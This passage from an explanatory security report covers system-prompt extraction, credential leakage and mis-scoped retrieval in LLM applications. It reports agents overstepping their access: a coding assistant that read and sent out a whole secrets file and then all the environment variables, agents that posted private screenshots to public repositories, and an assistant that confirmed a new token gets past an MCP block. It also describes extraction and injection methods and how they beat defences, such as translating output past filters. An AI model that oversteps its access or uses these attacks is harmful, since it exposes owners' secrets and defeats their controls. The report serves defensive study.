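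A judge model counted any fragment, paraphrase or helpful hint as a leak, so GPT-4.1-mini's 96% can include prompts it revealed only in part. The published rates for three of the models have denominators of 29, 30 and 34 rather than 46, so the researchers apparently tested those models on fewer prompts.

Agents are harder to attack because the user often sees only what an agent does, not what the model wrote. Li and colleagues express this as y = f(LLM(x | θ)), where θ is the system prompt, x the query, and f the processing that turns the model's text into the visible result y. In a plain chatbot f leaves the text unchanged, but in an agent that controls a screen it may turn a page of reasoning into one click. The researchers therefore built a web page that displayed their queries as ordinary text and had a box where the agent typed its answers.

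They tested six such agents, with these results for ExtraHerO:

| Agent | Platform | Semantic similarity (of 100) | Keywords recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | Phone | 82 | 77% |
| AppAgent | Phone | 83 | 33% |
| BrowserUse | Web | 86 | 27% |
| SeeAct | Web | 78 | 4% |
| Agent-S | PC | 87 | 35% |
| UFO | PC | 79 | 17% |

Five older attacks recovered no keywords in 24 of their 30 trials on these agents. On an ordinary chatbot running GPT-4o, with 150 prompts of about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens, ExtraHerO recovered 31% of the keywords and the best older attack recovered 20%, so both missed most of the specific content. The paper limits the number of queries at each stage but doesn't state the limit, so it is hard to estimate how many queries an extraction would take.

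Li and colleagues also tested whether a stolen prompt helps with a later attack. Their prompt injection against the chatbot succeeded 13% of the time without an extracted prompt and 77% of the time with the one ExtraHerO had recovered. Some of the gain may come from gentler phrasing, because the two injections were worded differently. The first bluntly told the model to ignore its instructions, while the second presented its demand as a confirmation that the model had received the text.

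### Instructions not to reveal the prompt

Most developers who defend a prompt add a sentence forbidding the model to disclose it. About 52% of the leaking applications in Yang and colleagues' sample had such a sentence, and in several hundred of them it failed against publicly available queries. Neither these applications nor the prompts that Patsakis and colleagues studied can be used to estimate how often such a sentence works, because all of them leaked.

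In laboratory tests, the benefit ranged from slight to substantial. With an added instruction, the share of keywords that ExtraHerO recovered fell from 50% to 15%. (The undefended figure is higher than the 31% in the main test, so the two tests probably used different prompts.) Li and colleagues say they did not design any of their attacks to get past a defence. A real attacker who met a refusal would try something else, so the drop measures the instruction's effect on an attacker who hasn't prepared for it. Results were mixed for three of the older attacks, which work from ordinary outputs. output2prompt and PRSA did slightly better with the instruction in place, which may be noise. T-GPS recovered 13% of the keywords instead of 20%, although its semantic similarity stayed the same.

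Zheng and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they planted known prompts in four frontier models. A plain order not to reveal the prompt lowered extraction quality by 6.0%, and a longer text describing the known types of attack lowered it by 18.4%. Their agent could switch strategies when one failed, which presumably explains part of the difference. Another part comes from their measure, semantic similarity, on which ExtraHerO's score fell only from 81 to 73, or about 11%. The instruction seems to have kept the attacker from getting many exact names, but not the general meaning of the prompt.

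Sahu and colleagues tried rewriting the whole prompt before deployment. A reasoning model turned a loose request for confidentiality into explicit rules that covered partial disclosure and took priority over user requests. The leak rate for YAML fell from 61% to 4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 96% to 63% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 89% to 54% on Llama 3 8B. These rates come from the same fixed request as before. Since one extra word could raise the success rate, an attacker who varied the wording would probably have done better. The same model rewrote the prompts and judged the leaks, and the researchers didn't measure whether the rewritten prompts still did their original job.

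Yang and colleagues looked inside the model for the reason that added instructions fail. For each token it writes, a model gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

A token's attention weight grows exponentially with its score, so a token whose score is higher by 2 receives e², or about 7.4, times the weight. In successful attacks, weight moved away from the defensive instruction and towards the attacker's query during the first part of the answer, which Yang and colleagues call *attention drift*. The attacker's tokens start with a moderately higher score, and the exponential turns this into a large difference in weight. This association doesn't prove that the drift causes the leak, but it is consistent with the evidence that a well-chosen query often overrides the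 instruction even though both remain in the context.

Adding defensive instructions to a system prompt takes almost no effort. Yang and colleagues compared seven defences and found that those based on extra wording generally kept the application useful but gave limited protection.

### Optimised shields

Defenders can use software to search for more effective wording, just as attackers do. Jawad and Brunel's PSM appends a short text, the shield, to the system prompt. It looks for the shield that makes leakage as small as possible while the prompt's usefulness with the shield added stays above a set threshold, for example 90% of the original.

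A language model proposes five shields. The software tests each against 50 attack queries that combine a distraction, a request for repetition and a change of format, and checks how the model answers ordinary questions. It then shows the best shields and their scores to the language model, which proposes five more, for up to ten rounds. The search can require up to 2,500 attack responses for one prompt, and a developer who later changes the prompt may have to repeat it. The finished shield adds only a few lines of text to each request, and the developer needs no access to the model's internals.

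Leakage is a smoothed version of the worst result among the 50 queries. If rₐ is the ROUGE-L recall for query *a*, then

L = (1/10) · ln Σₐ exp(10 · rₐ)

Because L sums over all 50 queries, it is 0.39 even when no query recovers a word (ln 50 / 10 ≈ 0.39). The search can stop once L is below 0.65, provided the shield also preserves usefulness. If all 50 queries did equally well, an L of 0.65 would mean that each recovered about 26% of the prompt.

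Jawad and Brunel tested the shields on 60 prompts and three models, with attack collections that the search had not used. The table gives average success rates, scored by a judge model, on the 30 application-style prompts. The right-hand column shows results for the same 59 Raccoon templates with a request to answer in another language.

| Defence | Raccoon: GPT-5-mini / GPT-4.1-mini / GPT-4o-mini | Raccoon with translation: same models |
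|---|---|---|
| None | 42% / 59% / 27% | 35% / 59% / 17% |
| Plain instruction | 28% / 51% / 11% | not reported |
| Decoy prompt placed first | 39% / 41% / 32% | not reported |
| Filter on five-word sequences | 18% / 3% / 5% | 32% / 48% / 11% |
| PSM shield | 8% / 5% / 4% | 9% / 6% / 3% |

The shield did far better than a plain instruction and held up against translation. The search had minimised only word overlap, so the low rates from a judge that assessed meaning are encouraging. Usefulness was between 99.7% and 114.8% of the original. It was measured by how close the answers were to reference answers from GPT-4o, so a score above 100% means the answers were more like GPT-4o's, not necessarily more useful.

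However, these averages understate the risk from an attacker who makes repeated attempts. The 4% attack success rate is an average over 59 templates, and an attacker can try all of them. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.96⁵⁹, or about 91%. They surely aren't independent, since some prompts probably leak to many templates and others to none, so the true figure may be much lower. Still, the average doesn't measure what matters to an application owner, which is the chance that at least one attempt works. The attack collections were also fixed in advance. Nobody tried to write queries against a particular shield, and Jawad and Brunel leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

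### Filters on the answer

An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. The filter in the table blocks any answer that shares five consecutive words with the system prompt. On GPT-4.1-mini, it cut the attack success rate from 59% to 3%, but a simple adapted attack, asking for a translation, brought the rate back up to 48%. The paraphrase of Corvane's prompt would also have passed the filter, because it shares no five-word sequence with the original.

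PromptKeeper, a defence from 2024, uses a statistical test to check whether an answer depends too closely on the system prompt. If it does, PromptKeeper discards the answer and has the model write a new one using a dummy prompt. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested PromptKeeper against two automated attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, the second of which trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. With PromptKeeper, the output contained the real prompt word for word in at most 3% of cases, compared with 9% to 33% with a simple filter and 74% to 98% with no defence. The four target models were GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, all old or small by the standards of 2026.

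The protection makes applications less useful because good answers depend on the system prompt. If a customer asks Corvane's assistant what it can do, an honest reply will resemble its instructions, and an answer written from a dummy prompt may be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, output detection protected better than added wording but made the applications less useful.

### Watching the queries

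Nayan and colleagues' own defence, AdvGuard, sits in front of the model and reads only the user's messages, not the system prompt or the model's answers. A small classifier first scores each message and blocks those that look like extraction attempts. AdvGuard then links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough, so repeated rephrasings of the same question form a large connected group. A statistical test picks out groups whose total similarity is unusually high, and a neural network decides from the pattern of links whether the group looks like an attack or legitimate use, such as repeatedly editing a letter. If it looks like an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

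In tests that mixed attacks with ordinary questions, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the others. It added about 33 milliseconds to each message. With AdvGuard running, PLeak and LeakAgent recovered the exact prompt in at most 1% of cases, compared with 73% to 95% without it. Partial leakage was sometimes higher. On Qwen 2.5, for example, LeakAgent's outputs had an average word-overlap score of 0.52 with AdvGuard, compared with 0.34 with PromptKeeper.

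The highest false alarm rate in these tests was 3.4%, and most were below 1%. But one in ten test messages was an attack, and attacks are far rarer in real traffic. Suppose Corvane receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. At 3.4%, AdvGuard would stop about 3,400 legitimate messages to catch the 100 attacks, so roughly 97% of its alarms would be false. Even at 0.5%, it would stop about 500 legitimate messages.

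AdvGuard's group analysis also starts late, because it waits until a group contains 30 messages. Until then, AdvGuard relies on the classifier alone. JustAsk needed an average of 4.8 turns against closed commercial models, and Sahu and colleagues' format requests took one, so such attacks would be over before the group analysis began. The classifier might stop them. It caught at least 95% of attack messages in one set of tests, but only 69% by itself in another set, where attacks were hidden among ordinary conversations.

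PLeak and LeakAgent could react to AdvGuard's refusals, which made the test harder than one with a fixed list of queries, but neither attack was built to look harmless to AdvGuard. Nayan and colleagues argue that an attacker who paraphrases heavily or spreads the queries over several accounts would need more queries and make slower progress. They didn't measure this, and their threat model excludes cooperation between accounts. All the test messages were in English.

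### Replacing the text

The defences described so far leave a readable system prompt in the context. Some researchers instead replace it with a *soft prompt*. Software normally converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before the model processes it. A soft prompt consists of vectors that correspond to no words, which an optimiser adjusts until the model behaves as it did with the original text.

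ProxyPrompt (2025) replaces the system prompt with an optimised substitute that preserves the application's answers to honest questions but makes no sense if someone extracts it, as Jawad and Brunel describe. System vectors, also from 2025, encode the instructions as vectors inside the model, so the context no longer contains the text. Prompt obfuscation replaces the original prompt with an equivalent that is hard to interpret. In Nayan and colleagues' tests, it reduced word-for-word leaks of the full prompt to between 1% and 14%.

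System vectors and obfuscation replace the readable system prompt, so a request to repeat the instructions has no original text to copy. This is a stronger defence than telling the model not to reveal them. But these methods require inserting vectors into the model, which a developer who rents a closed model through an API generally can't do, so they mainly suit the platforms that run the models. Yang and colleagues found that both methods made applications less useful. Their method, AREA, keeps the readable prompt and the instruction not to reveal it, and adds a soft prompt that draws the model's attention back to that instruction. They report about the same protection as the two replacement methods, with usefulness more than 33% higher on average and optimisation nearly three times as fast.

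Vectors also don't hide what the application does. Users could still infer Corvane's refund limit from the assistant's behaviour, so replacing the text mainly protects the wording the developer spent months tuning.

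## Credentials in prompts, tool definitions and tool outputs

Developers can tolerate a leaked system prompt if their servers enforce the rules in it, but not a leaked *credential*, which is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of who is calling. Someone who learns Corvane's refund limit still has to get the refund from Corvane. But anyone with a key can send requests directly to the service that issued it, without using the assistant, and has the owner's rights until somebody revokes the key.

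Thieves can try stolen credentials within seconds, while owners often leave leaked ones working for years. A security researcher who writes as hrbrmstr (2026) runs decoy machines that hold bait credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. On 29 August a machine in Tokyo collected 17 sets of them, and within ten seconds someone was trying them on Bedrock, AWS's language model service. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) retested credentials that had leaked on GitHub and still worked in 2022, and found that more than 64% of them also worked in January 2026.

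### How credentials enter the context

**Prompt templates.** A developer may write a key into the system prompt so that the model can use it in a tool call. Keys can also end up in the instruction file that a coding agent loads at the start of every session. Radware's *The New .env* describes a troubleshooting note in such a file that included both a placeholder and the author's real key, and labelled the real one.

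**Tool descriptions and configuration.** A key in a tool's description, perhaps as part of an example call, reaches the model with every request. Keys can also leak from configuration files. Many applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in November 2024. A configuration file tells the application how to start each tool server and often contains the server's key. GitGuardian found that the setup guides for popular MCP servers often tell developers to put keys directly in these files. The model doesn't need the key, because the host application handles all contact with the data source (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, *Systematization of Knowledge*, 2025). The key still enters the context if an agent opens the file or a server prints its settings in an error message.

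**Tool outputs.** Programmers often print a program's settings, which can include credentials, when debugging. Agent frameworks feed this output into the model's context. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent, and attributed 73.5% of the vulnerabilities to such debugging output. A tool can also return a password that someone typed into a ticket or chat. In GitGuardian's 2025 data, 28% of incidents occurred entirely outside code, in services such as Slack and Jira. Companies also let assistants search these services.

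Users paste code into chatbots without removing the keys. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey traced a working AWS key connected to a Brazilian lending company to a chatbot conversation. The conversation was in a public dataset, and about 18 copies of it were online.

**Files that a coding agent reads.** In November 2026, TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* described a quality assurance engineer who asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token in an environment file, which holds settings that programs read when they start. The file also contained production passwords, a token for a human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside model service.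 When it worked on a fresh copy of the project without the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead and exposed more passwords.

This case comes from NordLayer, a security vendor that observed a session through its monitoring product. TechRadar names neither the company nor the assistant, so outsiders can't check the details, and it reports no misuse of the passwords. It is plausible, though, that the assistant needed one token for its task and took everything stored beside it.

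### Where the copies go

Suppose Marek, who runs Alder Freight's computers, once pasted a key into a support ticket so that a Corvane engineer could reproduce a failed export. The key gives access to all of Alder's invoices. When Dana asks about last night's failure, the lookup tool returns Marek's ticket, and the key enters the context. Copies may then exist in all of these places:

| Place | How the key gets there |
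|---|---|
| Ticket database and its backups | Marek pasted it into the ticket |
| Model provider's request logs | Corvane sends the ticket to the model, and sends it again with each later message in the session |
| Corvane's traces, the step-by-step records that developers use to find faults | The tracing software saves the tool output and the full request |
| Stored transcript | The application keeps the session so that Dana can return to it |
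| Memory | The assistant saves a note on how Alder's export signs in, and loads it in later sessions |
| Summaries | A model condenses the long conversation and keeps the key because it seems relevant to the fault |
| Dana's screen | The model quotes the ticket in its answer |

If Marek deletes the key from the ticket, the other copies remain. The memory and the summary are easy to overlook because they put the key into new contexts long after the original session.

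Copies also accumulate on developers' machines. GitGuardian analysed data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware stole from 6,943 machines and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. More than half of the machines were automated build servers rather than personal computers.

The provider's copy is outside Corvane's control. To test what happens to such copies, HD Moore of the security firm Dragos sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing bait credentials and web addresses between July and November 2026, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that each secret went to one provider in a single request, so any later use of it showed which route had leaked. At least three hosting providers showed signs of compromise. In the most serious case,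 thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys and tried some of them within hours.

Moore also found that some resellers could read and keep customers' prompts through ordinary logging. The Zero Data Retention setting, which is supposed to stop providers from storing prompts, did not reliably protect customers' prompts. The forwarding service OpenRouter later removed three model providers, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't show that every provider leaks. Moore advises companies that can't run a model themselves to deal directly with a major provider.

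### How many secrets researchers have found

Several counts from 2025 and 2026 cover files that agents use, and two of them concern a settings file that Claude Code creates. Claude Code asks the user for permission before running most shell commands. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains that if the user tells it not to ask again, Claude Code may save the exact command, including any password, in that file. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports Lakera's count of these files, and iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports a later count by the security firm Apiiro.

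| Count | What the researchers searched | How they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian | MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025 | Automatic detectors, then a check of whether each credential worked | 24,008 unique secrets, of which 2,117 worked |
| Radware | About 100,000 agent instruction and prompt files on public GitHub | Broad text patterns, then a language model's verdict, then manual review | About 100 valuable secrets and 300 minor ones, such as test passwords |
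| Apiiro, reported by iTnews | 104,185 Claude Code settings files on public GitHub | A search for real secrets, without testing whether they worked | 1,122 files with at least one secret |
| Lakera, reported by TechTalks | About 46,500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code | A search for the settings file and for working credentials in it | 428 settings files, 33 of them with working credentials |
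| *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* | 17,022 skills, sampled from 170,226 in a marketplace | Code analysis, and test runs with fake credentials | 520 affected skills |

These results can't be combined into a single leak rate because the researchers counted different things. Even the meaning of "live" varies. Radware calls its roughly 100 valuable secrets live, but found that 60% of the keys it could test with the issuing services still worked. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* counted skills that would expose a credential when run, as well as skills that contained one. GitGuardian, Radware, Apiiro and Lakera all sell security products.

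Radware's count comes closest to measuring secrets in contexts, because agents load instruction files in full. Radware found 23 real credentials in the 15,000 prompt files for GitHub's Copilot assistant, or about one for every 650 files. By contrast, many of the keys in MCP configuration files may never have reached a model. However, all these counts cover public material, and developers are less careful in private. GitGuardian found secrets in 32.2% of internal code repositories and 5.6% of public ones. None of the five counts covers the contexts of deployed applications such as Corvane's.

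Researchers also disagree about who is responsible. Radware found signs of AI authorship in only 10% to 16% of the commits (saved code changes) that added a secret to an instruction file, so people typed in most of the secrets. For the settings files, Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that users must have committed them manually, because Claude Code tells the version-control program Git to ignore the file. But Apiiro found that this instruction is stored only on the developer's machine, not in the project. In 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the file, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*.

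### Keeping the key outside the model

OWASP advises developers to keep credentials in systems that the model doesn't access directly. One way to do this is *credential brokering*, in which the model requests an action and other software supplies the key. For Corvane's ticket lookup, it could work like this:

1. The model writes a call that names the action and the search terms, such as "failed export". The call contains no key.
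2. Corvane's code checks that the assistant may perform this action. It takes Dana's identity and employer from her login, not from anything the model has written.
3. The code asks a vault, a separate service that stores secrets, for a token that can only read Alder's tickets and expires after five minutes. (In some designs, the token carries Dana's own rights instead of the application's.)
4. The code attaches the token and sends the request to a fixed address. If the model could choose the address, an attacker might get the token sent to their own server.
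5. When the reply arrives, the code strips out tokens, login details and debugging output. It passes the model only the fields needed to answer Dana. The trace records that a lookup took place, but not the token.

Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* recommends a similar arrangement for MCP, in which the client refers to a temporary token held in a vault. It calls passing credentials through the client "theoretically" the safest method, if developers implement it correctly. In a statement to SC Media, AWS also advised customers to have their software use temporary keys instead of long-term ones. This advice follows from how the systems work, and the sources don't measure how many leaks it prevents.

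A short lifetime helps most when a thief finds the token later, in a log or transcript. If the bait keys in Moore's experiment had expired after five minutes, they would have been useless several hours later. But the thief on hrbrmstr's decoy needed only ten seconds, so the token also needs narrow rights to limit the damage before it expires.

Brokering is harder with coding agents, because they can run commands on a computer that holds many credentials. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives example rules that stop the agent from reading environment files and a secrets folder. Such rules would have protected the file in NordLayer's case, but probably not the environment variables that the assistant retrieved when the file was missing. Radware and GitGuardian both suggest storing keys in environment variables instead of in files. That keeps a key out of a public repository, but an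 agent that can list the variables will still see it. The broker therefore has to run where the agent can't inspect it, for example under a separate account or on another machine.

The broker is also an attractive target for attackers because it can obtain so many keys. GitGuardian found a flaw in Smithery, a service that hosts MCP servers. The flaw exposed a token with excessive rights, which would let an attacker run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers.

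### Redaction, scanning and rotation

Brokering wouldn't have kept Marek's key out of the context. The broker protects the token it uses for the lookup, but Marek's key is in the ticket's text. Corvane also needs *redaction*, in which software finds secrets in text and replaces them with a marker. This has to happen before the text goes to the model, because if Corvane cleans only its own logs, the provider still receives the key.

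Redaction works best on keys with a recognisable form, such as a fixed prefix followed by a long random string. It can miss a password that looks like an ordinary word, and broader patterns also match a lot of harmless text. Radware's patterns flagged 24,441 files, which contained about 400 real secrets. Most of the other matches were placeholders, references to environment variables and keys meant to be public. If Corvane redacted everything that matched such patterns, the assistant would often lose details it needed to answer a question.

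*Secret scanning* applies similar detection to stored files, such as code repositories. Apiiro ran two popular scanners on the 1,122 settings files that contained secrets. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, and neither flagged the remaining 215 (19%). Both tools often miss passwords typed as part of a command. Scanning also comes too late for a key already in a live session, and Corvane can't scan its provider's logs. According to Radware, public scans can't cover private repositories or files that never leave a developer's computer.

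Some security teams fix only the secrets that a scanner can confirm still work. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, warns that this approach misses 46% of critical secrets, because many private passwords and custom tokens can't be tested automatically.

The owner of a leaked key has to *rotate* it, which means issuing a new key and revoking the old one. Revocation disables every copy, including those nobody has found. Ayrey calls rotation the only fix for a key that has entered a public dataset. One key pasted into a single ChatGPT conversation ended up in 1,131 datasets, and nobody could realistically have deleted it from all of them.

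Owners delay revoking an old key because several programs may use it and could break. Marek would have to issue a new key, install it in Alder's export job, check that the export runs, and then revoke the old one. Revoking the key may still not remove an intruder. The thieves in Moore's experiment used the stolen keys to add their own user accounts, which revoking the keys would not have removed. So Alder would also have to check its records for anything a thief had done with the key, including creating accounts.

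### Misuse without the key

An attacker who can't obtain a key may still get the model to use it. Suppose someone plants an instruction in a support ticket, and the model responds by requesting a refund to the attacker's account. The broker attaches a valid token and the payment service pays, even though the key never entered the context. Rich Harang of Nvidia gave developers the rule "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it", according to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025). The rule also applies to any action the model can call, so Corvane's server has to check the amount and the recipient as well as the token.

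Agents can also misuse their access even when no attacker is involved. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports that researchers at Glow Labs found internal images from more than 300 organisations on public GitHub pages. Developers had asked agents to prove that interface changes worked. The agents couldn't attach images to a private code review from the command line, so some published the images instead. At one manufacturer, an agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records.

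The agents in these cases had permission to use GitHub, and no key had leaked. A narrower permission could have prevented many of the leaks, for example one that let an agent add an image to an existing private review but not create a public repository. That permission would have to cover the developer's personal account too, because 93% of the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames.

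An employee can also bypass a restriction on an assistant by giving it a new token. In a second case from NordLayer, a company's MCP connection appeared to block an assistant from the company's internal documentation. An employee asked whether creating a new token would get around the block, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. To prevent this, the company would have had to restrict who could create tokens for the documentation service, because the limits on the MCP connection didn't apply to those tokens.

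## Retrieval that returns documents the user may not see

An assistant can reveal a confidential document even if no one steals a key or misuses a token. This can happen when retrieval is mis-scoped, as it was when Birch's setup notes ended up in the answer to Dana's question.

### How similarity search ranks chunks

As Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe it, a vector search returns the k chunks whose embeddings are most similar to the question's, where k is a number the developer has chosen. *RAGSmith* (2025), a framework for comparing retrieval methods, lists two common measures of similarity, the inner product and the cosine. The cosine similarity of a question q and a chunk d is

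cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖) = Σ qᵢdᵢ / (√Σ qᵢ² · √Σ dᵢ²)

The numerator multiplies the two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds the results. The denominator divides out both vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose Dana's question about the failed export becomes q = (4, 3, 0), and Corvane's shared index holds four chunks:

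| Chunk | Owner | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup notes describing a failed export | Birch | (8, 4, 1) | 0.98 |
| Export manual, page on error messages | Corvane | (2, 2, 1) | 0.93 |
| Setup notes naming the bank and file server | Alder | (2, 1, 2) | 0.73 |
| Fuel price list | Alder | (0, 3, 4) | 0.36 |

For Birch's notes, the numerator is 4×8 + 3×4 + 0×1 = 44. The vectors have lengths 5 and 9, so the score is 44/45, or 0.98. With k = 3, the application copies the first three chunks into Dana's context, with Birch's notes at the top. The notes describe the fault she asked about, so the search has worked as designed. The formula uses only the two embeddings, and neither records who may read the chunk.

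A minimum score wouldn't keep Birch's notes out, because they score highest. If Corvane restricted the search to its own manuals and Alder's files, the same formula would return the manual, Alder's setup notes and the fuel price list. The price list is included despite scoring only 0.36 because the search returns k chunks however poor the matches are. If the search is unrestricted, a question on which Alder has no relevant documents will tend to return another client's.

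### How the permission check goes missing

Developers usually limit a search with a *tenant filter*. Each chunk has a label naming its owner, and the search considers only chunks with the right label. In many vector stores the filter is optional, so a search without it still runs and covers every client's files. Corvane's chat window might apply the filter while a newer feature, such as one that drafts replies for support staff, does not, and tests on a single client's documents would pass either way.

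Some code drops the filter when it can't tell which client is asking, or repeats a search without the filter when the first search finds nothing. Elsewhere the model fills in the client's name, as it does in Corvane's ticket lookup, and a user who claims to work for Birch may get Birch's files. Many products also run a keyword search beside the vector search and merge the two rankings, which *RAGSmith* calls hybrid search. A filter on the vector search does not apply to the keyword search.

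The index usually holds more than any one user may read. The indexing program has to open every file, so the developer gives it a service account with broad access, and the file server checks only that account's rights. When a user searches later, the application reads the copy in the index without checking the user's rights on the file server. If the developer used an administrator's account, the index may also include folders that nobody meant to make searchable, such as personnel files.

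A more careful program also copies each file's access-control list, but it can still lose the list when splitting the file, because the list applies to the whole file and has to be attached to every chunk. Splitting can also mix text with different permissions. Suppose Alder's contract has an appendix on discounts that only its directors may read. If the program cuts the text every 300 tokens regardless of headings, one chunk may contain the end of the unrestricted section and the first few discounts.

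Permissions also go out of date. If Corvane updates the index every night, a clerk who left Alder's payroll team this morning can still search the team's files until tonight. Changes to groups are easier to miss than changes to files. Suppose the program stores the names of the payroll team's members with each chunk and re-reads a file only after someone edits it. Removing the clerk from the team doesn't edit any file, so the clerk's name could stay in the index for years.

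Researchers have published little on how often such faults occur, because most of them study deliberate attacks. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted 64 papers mainly about attacks, 42 of which involved malicious content planted before retrieval. Bodea and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and found that few stated exactly what kind of leak the work was meant to prevent.

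### Files shared too widely

A search can respect every permission and still show people things they shouldn't see, if the permissions are too broad. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files, returns only material the user already has permission to view. But according to *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), many employees can view far more than anyone intended. Companies share whole sites with all their staff, create public links and leave group memberships unreviewed for years. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks for companies introducing Copilot.

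The article's title comes from a sketch in which an employee asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February. The case is invented, but it could happen wherever such a file sits in a folder open to all staff, because a file's name doesn't restrict who can open it.

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his firm had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access to it. Zenity sells software for monitoring agents, and the article gives no figures or named companies to support this. But his explanation is convincing. Companies have long relied on the effort of searching to stop employees from finding badly protected files, and agents "don't get frustrated or tired".

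A tenant filter can't correct this kind of mistake. If someone at Alder uploads a list of salaries along with the setup notes and marks both as open to all staff, Dana can find the salaries by asking about pay, because Corvane's software follows the permissions Alder set.

### From a permitted chunk to a forbidden one

Some applications add a *knowledge graph* to the vector search to answer questions that require facts from several documents. A knowledge graph is a network of entities, such as people, companies and computer systems, with links between related ones. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes systems that identify the entities related to a question and start searching the graph from them. Other systems run a vector search first and take the entities from the chunks it returns.

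The second design can leak even when the vector search has a working tenant filter. Suppose Alder and Birch both use the payment service PayLink. Dana's question retrieves Alder's setup notes, which she is allowed to read. The notes mention PayLink, so the application moves to the PayLink node in the graph. That node belongs to no client, because it represents a company rather than a document. From there the application collects other chunks that mention PayLink, including Birch's contract, which Dana is not allowed to read. The filter doesn't block the contract because it applies only to the vector search, not to the two graph steps that follow.

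In *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, a single-author preprint, Thornton (2026) measured how often this happens. He generated 1,000 company documents for four tenants, with labels from "public" to "restricted", and built a graph of 2,785 nodes from them. The test user belonged to the engineering tenant and could read its public and internal documents. Thornton counted a leak whenever the context contained an item from another tenant or one labeled above the user's clearance. He then repeated the test on emails from the energy company Enron, treating departments as tenants, and on American companies' annual reports from the EDGAR database, treating industries as tenants.

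| Collection | Queries | Leaks with filtered vector search | Leaks after adding the graph | Average forbidden items per context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated company documents | 350 | 0 | 334 (95%) | 16.0 of 110 |
| 50,000 Enron emails | 200 | 0 | 139 (70%) | 7.1 of 45 |
| 887 sections of annual reports | 200 | 0 | 17 (8.5%) | 0.4 of 39 |

The 350 queries in the first row were ordinary work questions. Another 150, written to reach other tenants' data, leaked about as often (142 of 150), although each brought in slightly more. A user therefore needs no skill or bad intent to cause such a leak. (For the Enron row, the paper describes the queries in one place as 200 ordinary ones and in another as half ordinary and half adversarial.)

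Thornton regenerated the documents without deliberately sharing any entities between tenants, but this hardly helped, and 93% of the adversarial queries still leaked. The software that extracts entities also picks up dates, sums of money and general business terms, and unrelated documents may mention the same date. In 175 of the 334 ordinary queries that leaked, the first step didn't go through any of the entities he had planted as links. A better embedding model raised the leak rate on ordinary queries from 95% to 99%, probably because the chunks it retrieved mentioned more entities from which the application could start.

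The size of the graph search mattered more. With a limit of 100 nodes, about 93% of queries leaked. A limit of 50 nodes reduced this to about 66%, and with a limit of 25 the search stopped before it reached any forbidden chunk. Checking permissions again after the graph step also stopped every leak in the three collections.

These rates show how easily the fault spreads data, but not how much harm it does. An email from another department counted as a leak even if it was a routine announcement, and 92% of the Enron emails carried the "public" label. The annual reports are all public documents. The generated collection gives more reason for concern, because about seven of the 16 forbidden items for the test user had the highest label, "restricted". This estimate comes from Thornton's severity score, which counts a restricted item twice and any other forbidden item once, and which averaged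 22.9 for 16.0 items. But his undefended system had no permission check on the graph, and he didn't survey how many commercial products are built that way.

### Why these leaks go unnoticed

A search that wrongly includes documents the user may not see runs without a refusal or an error, so its log entry looks like any other. A file server, by contrast, refuses to open a forbidden file and can record the attempt.

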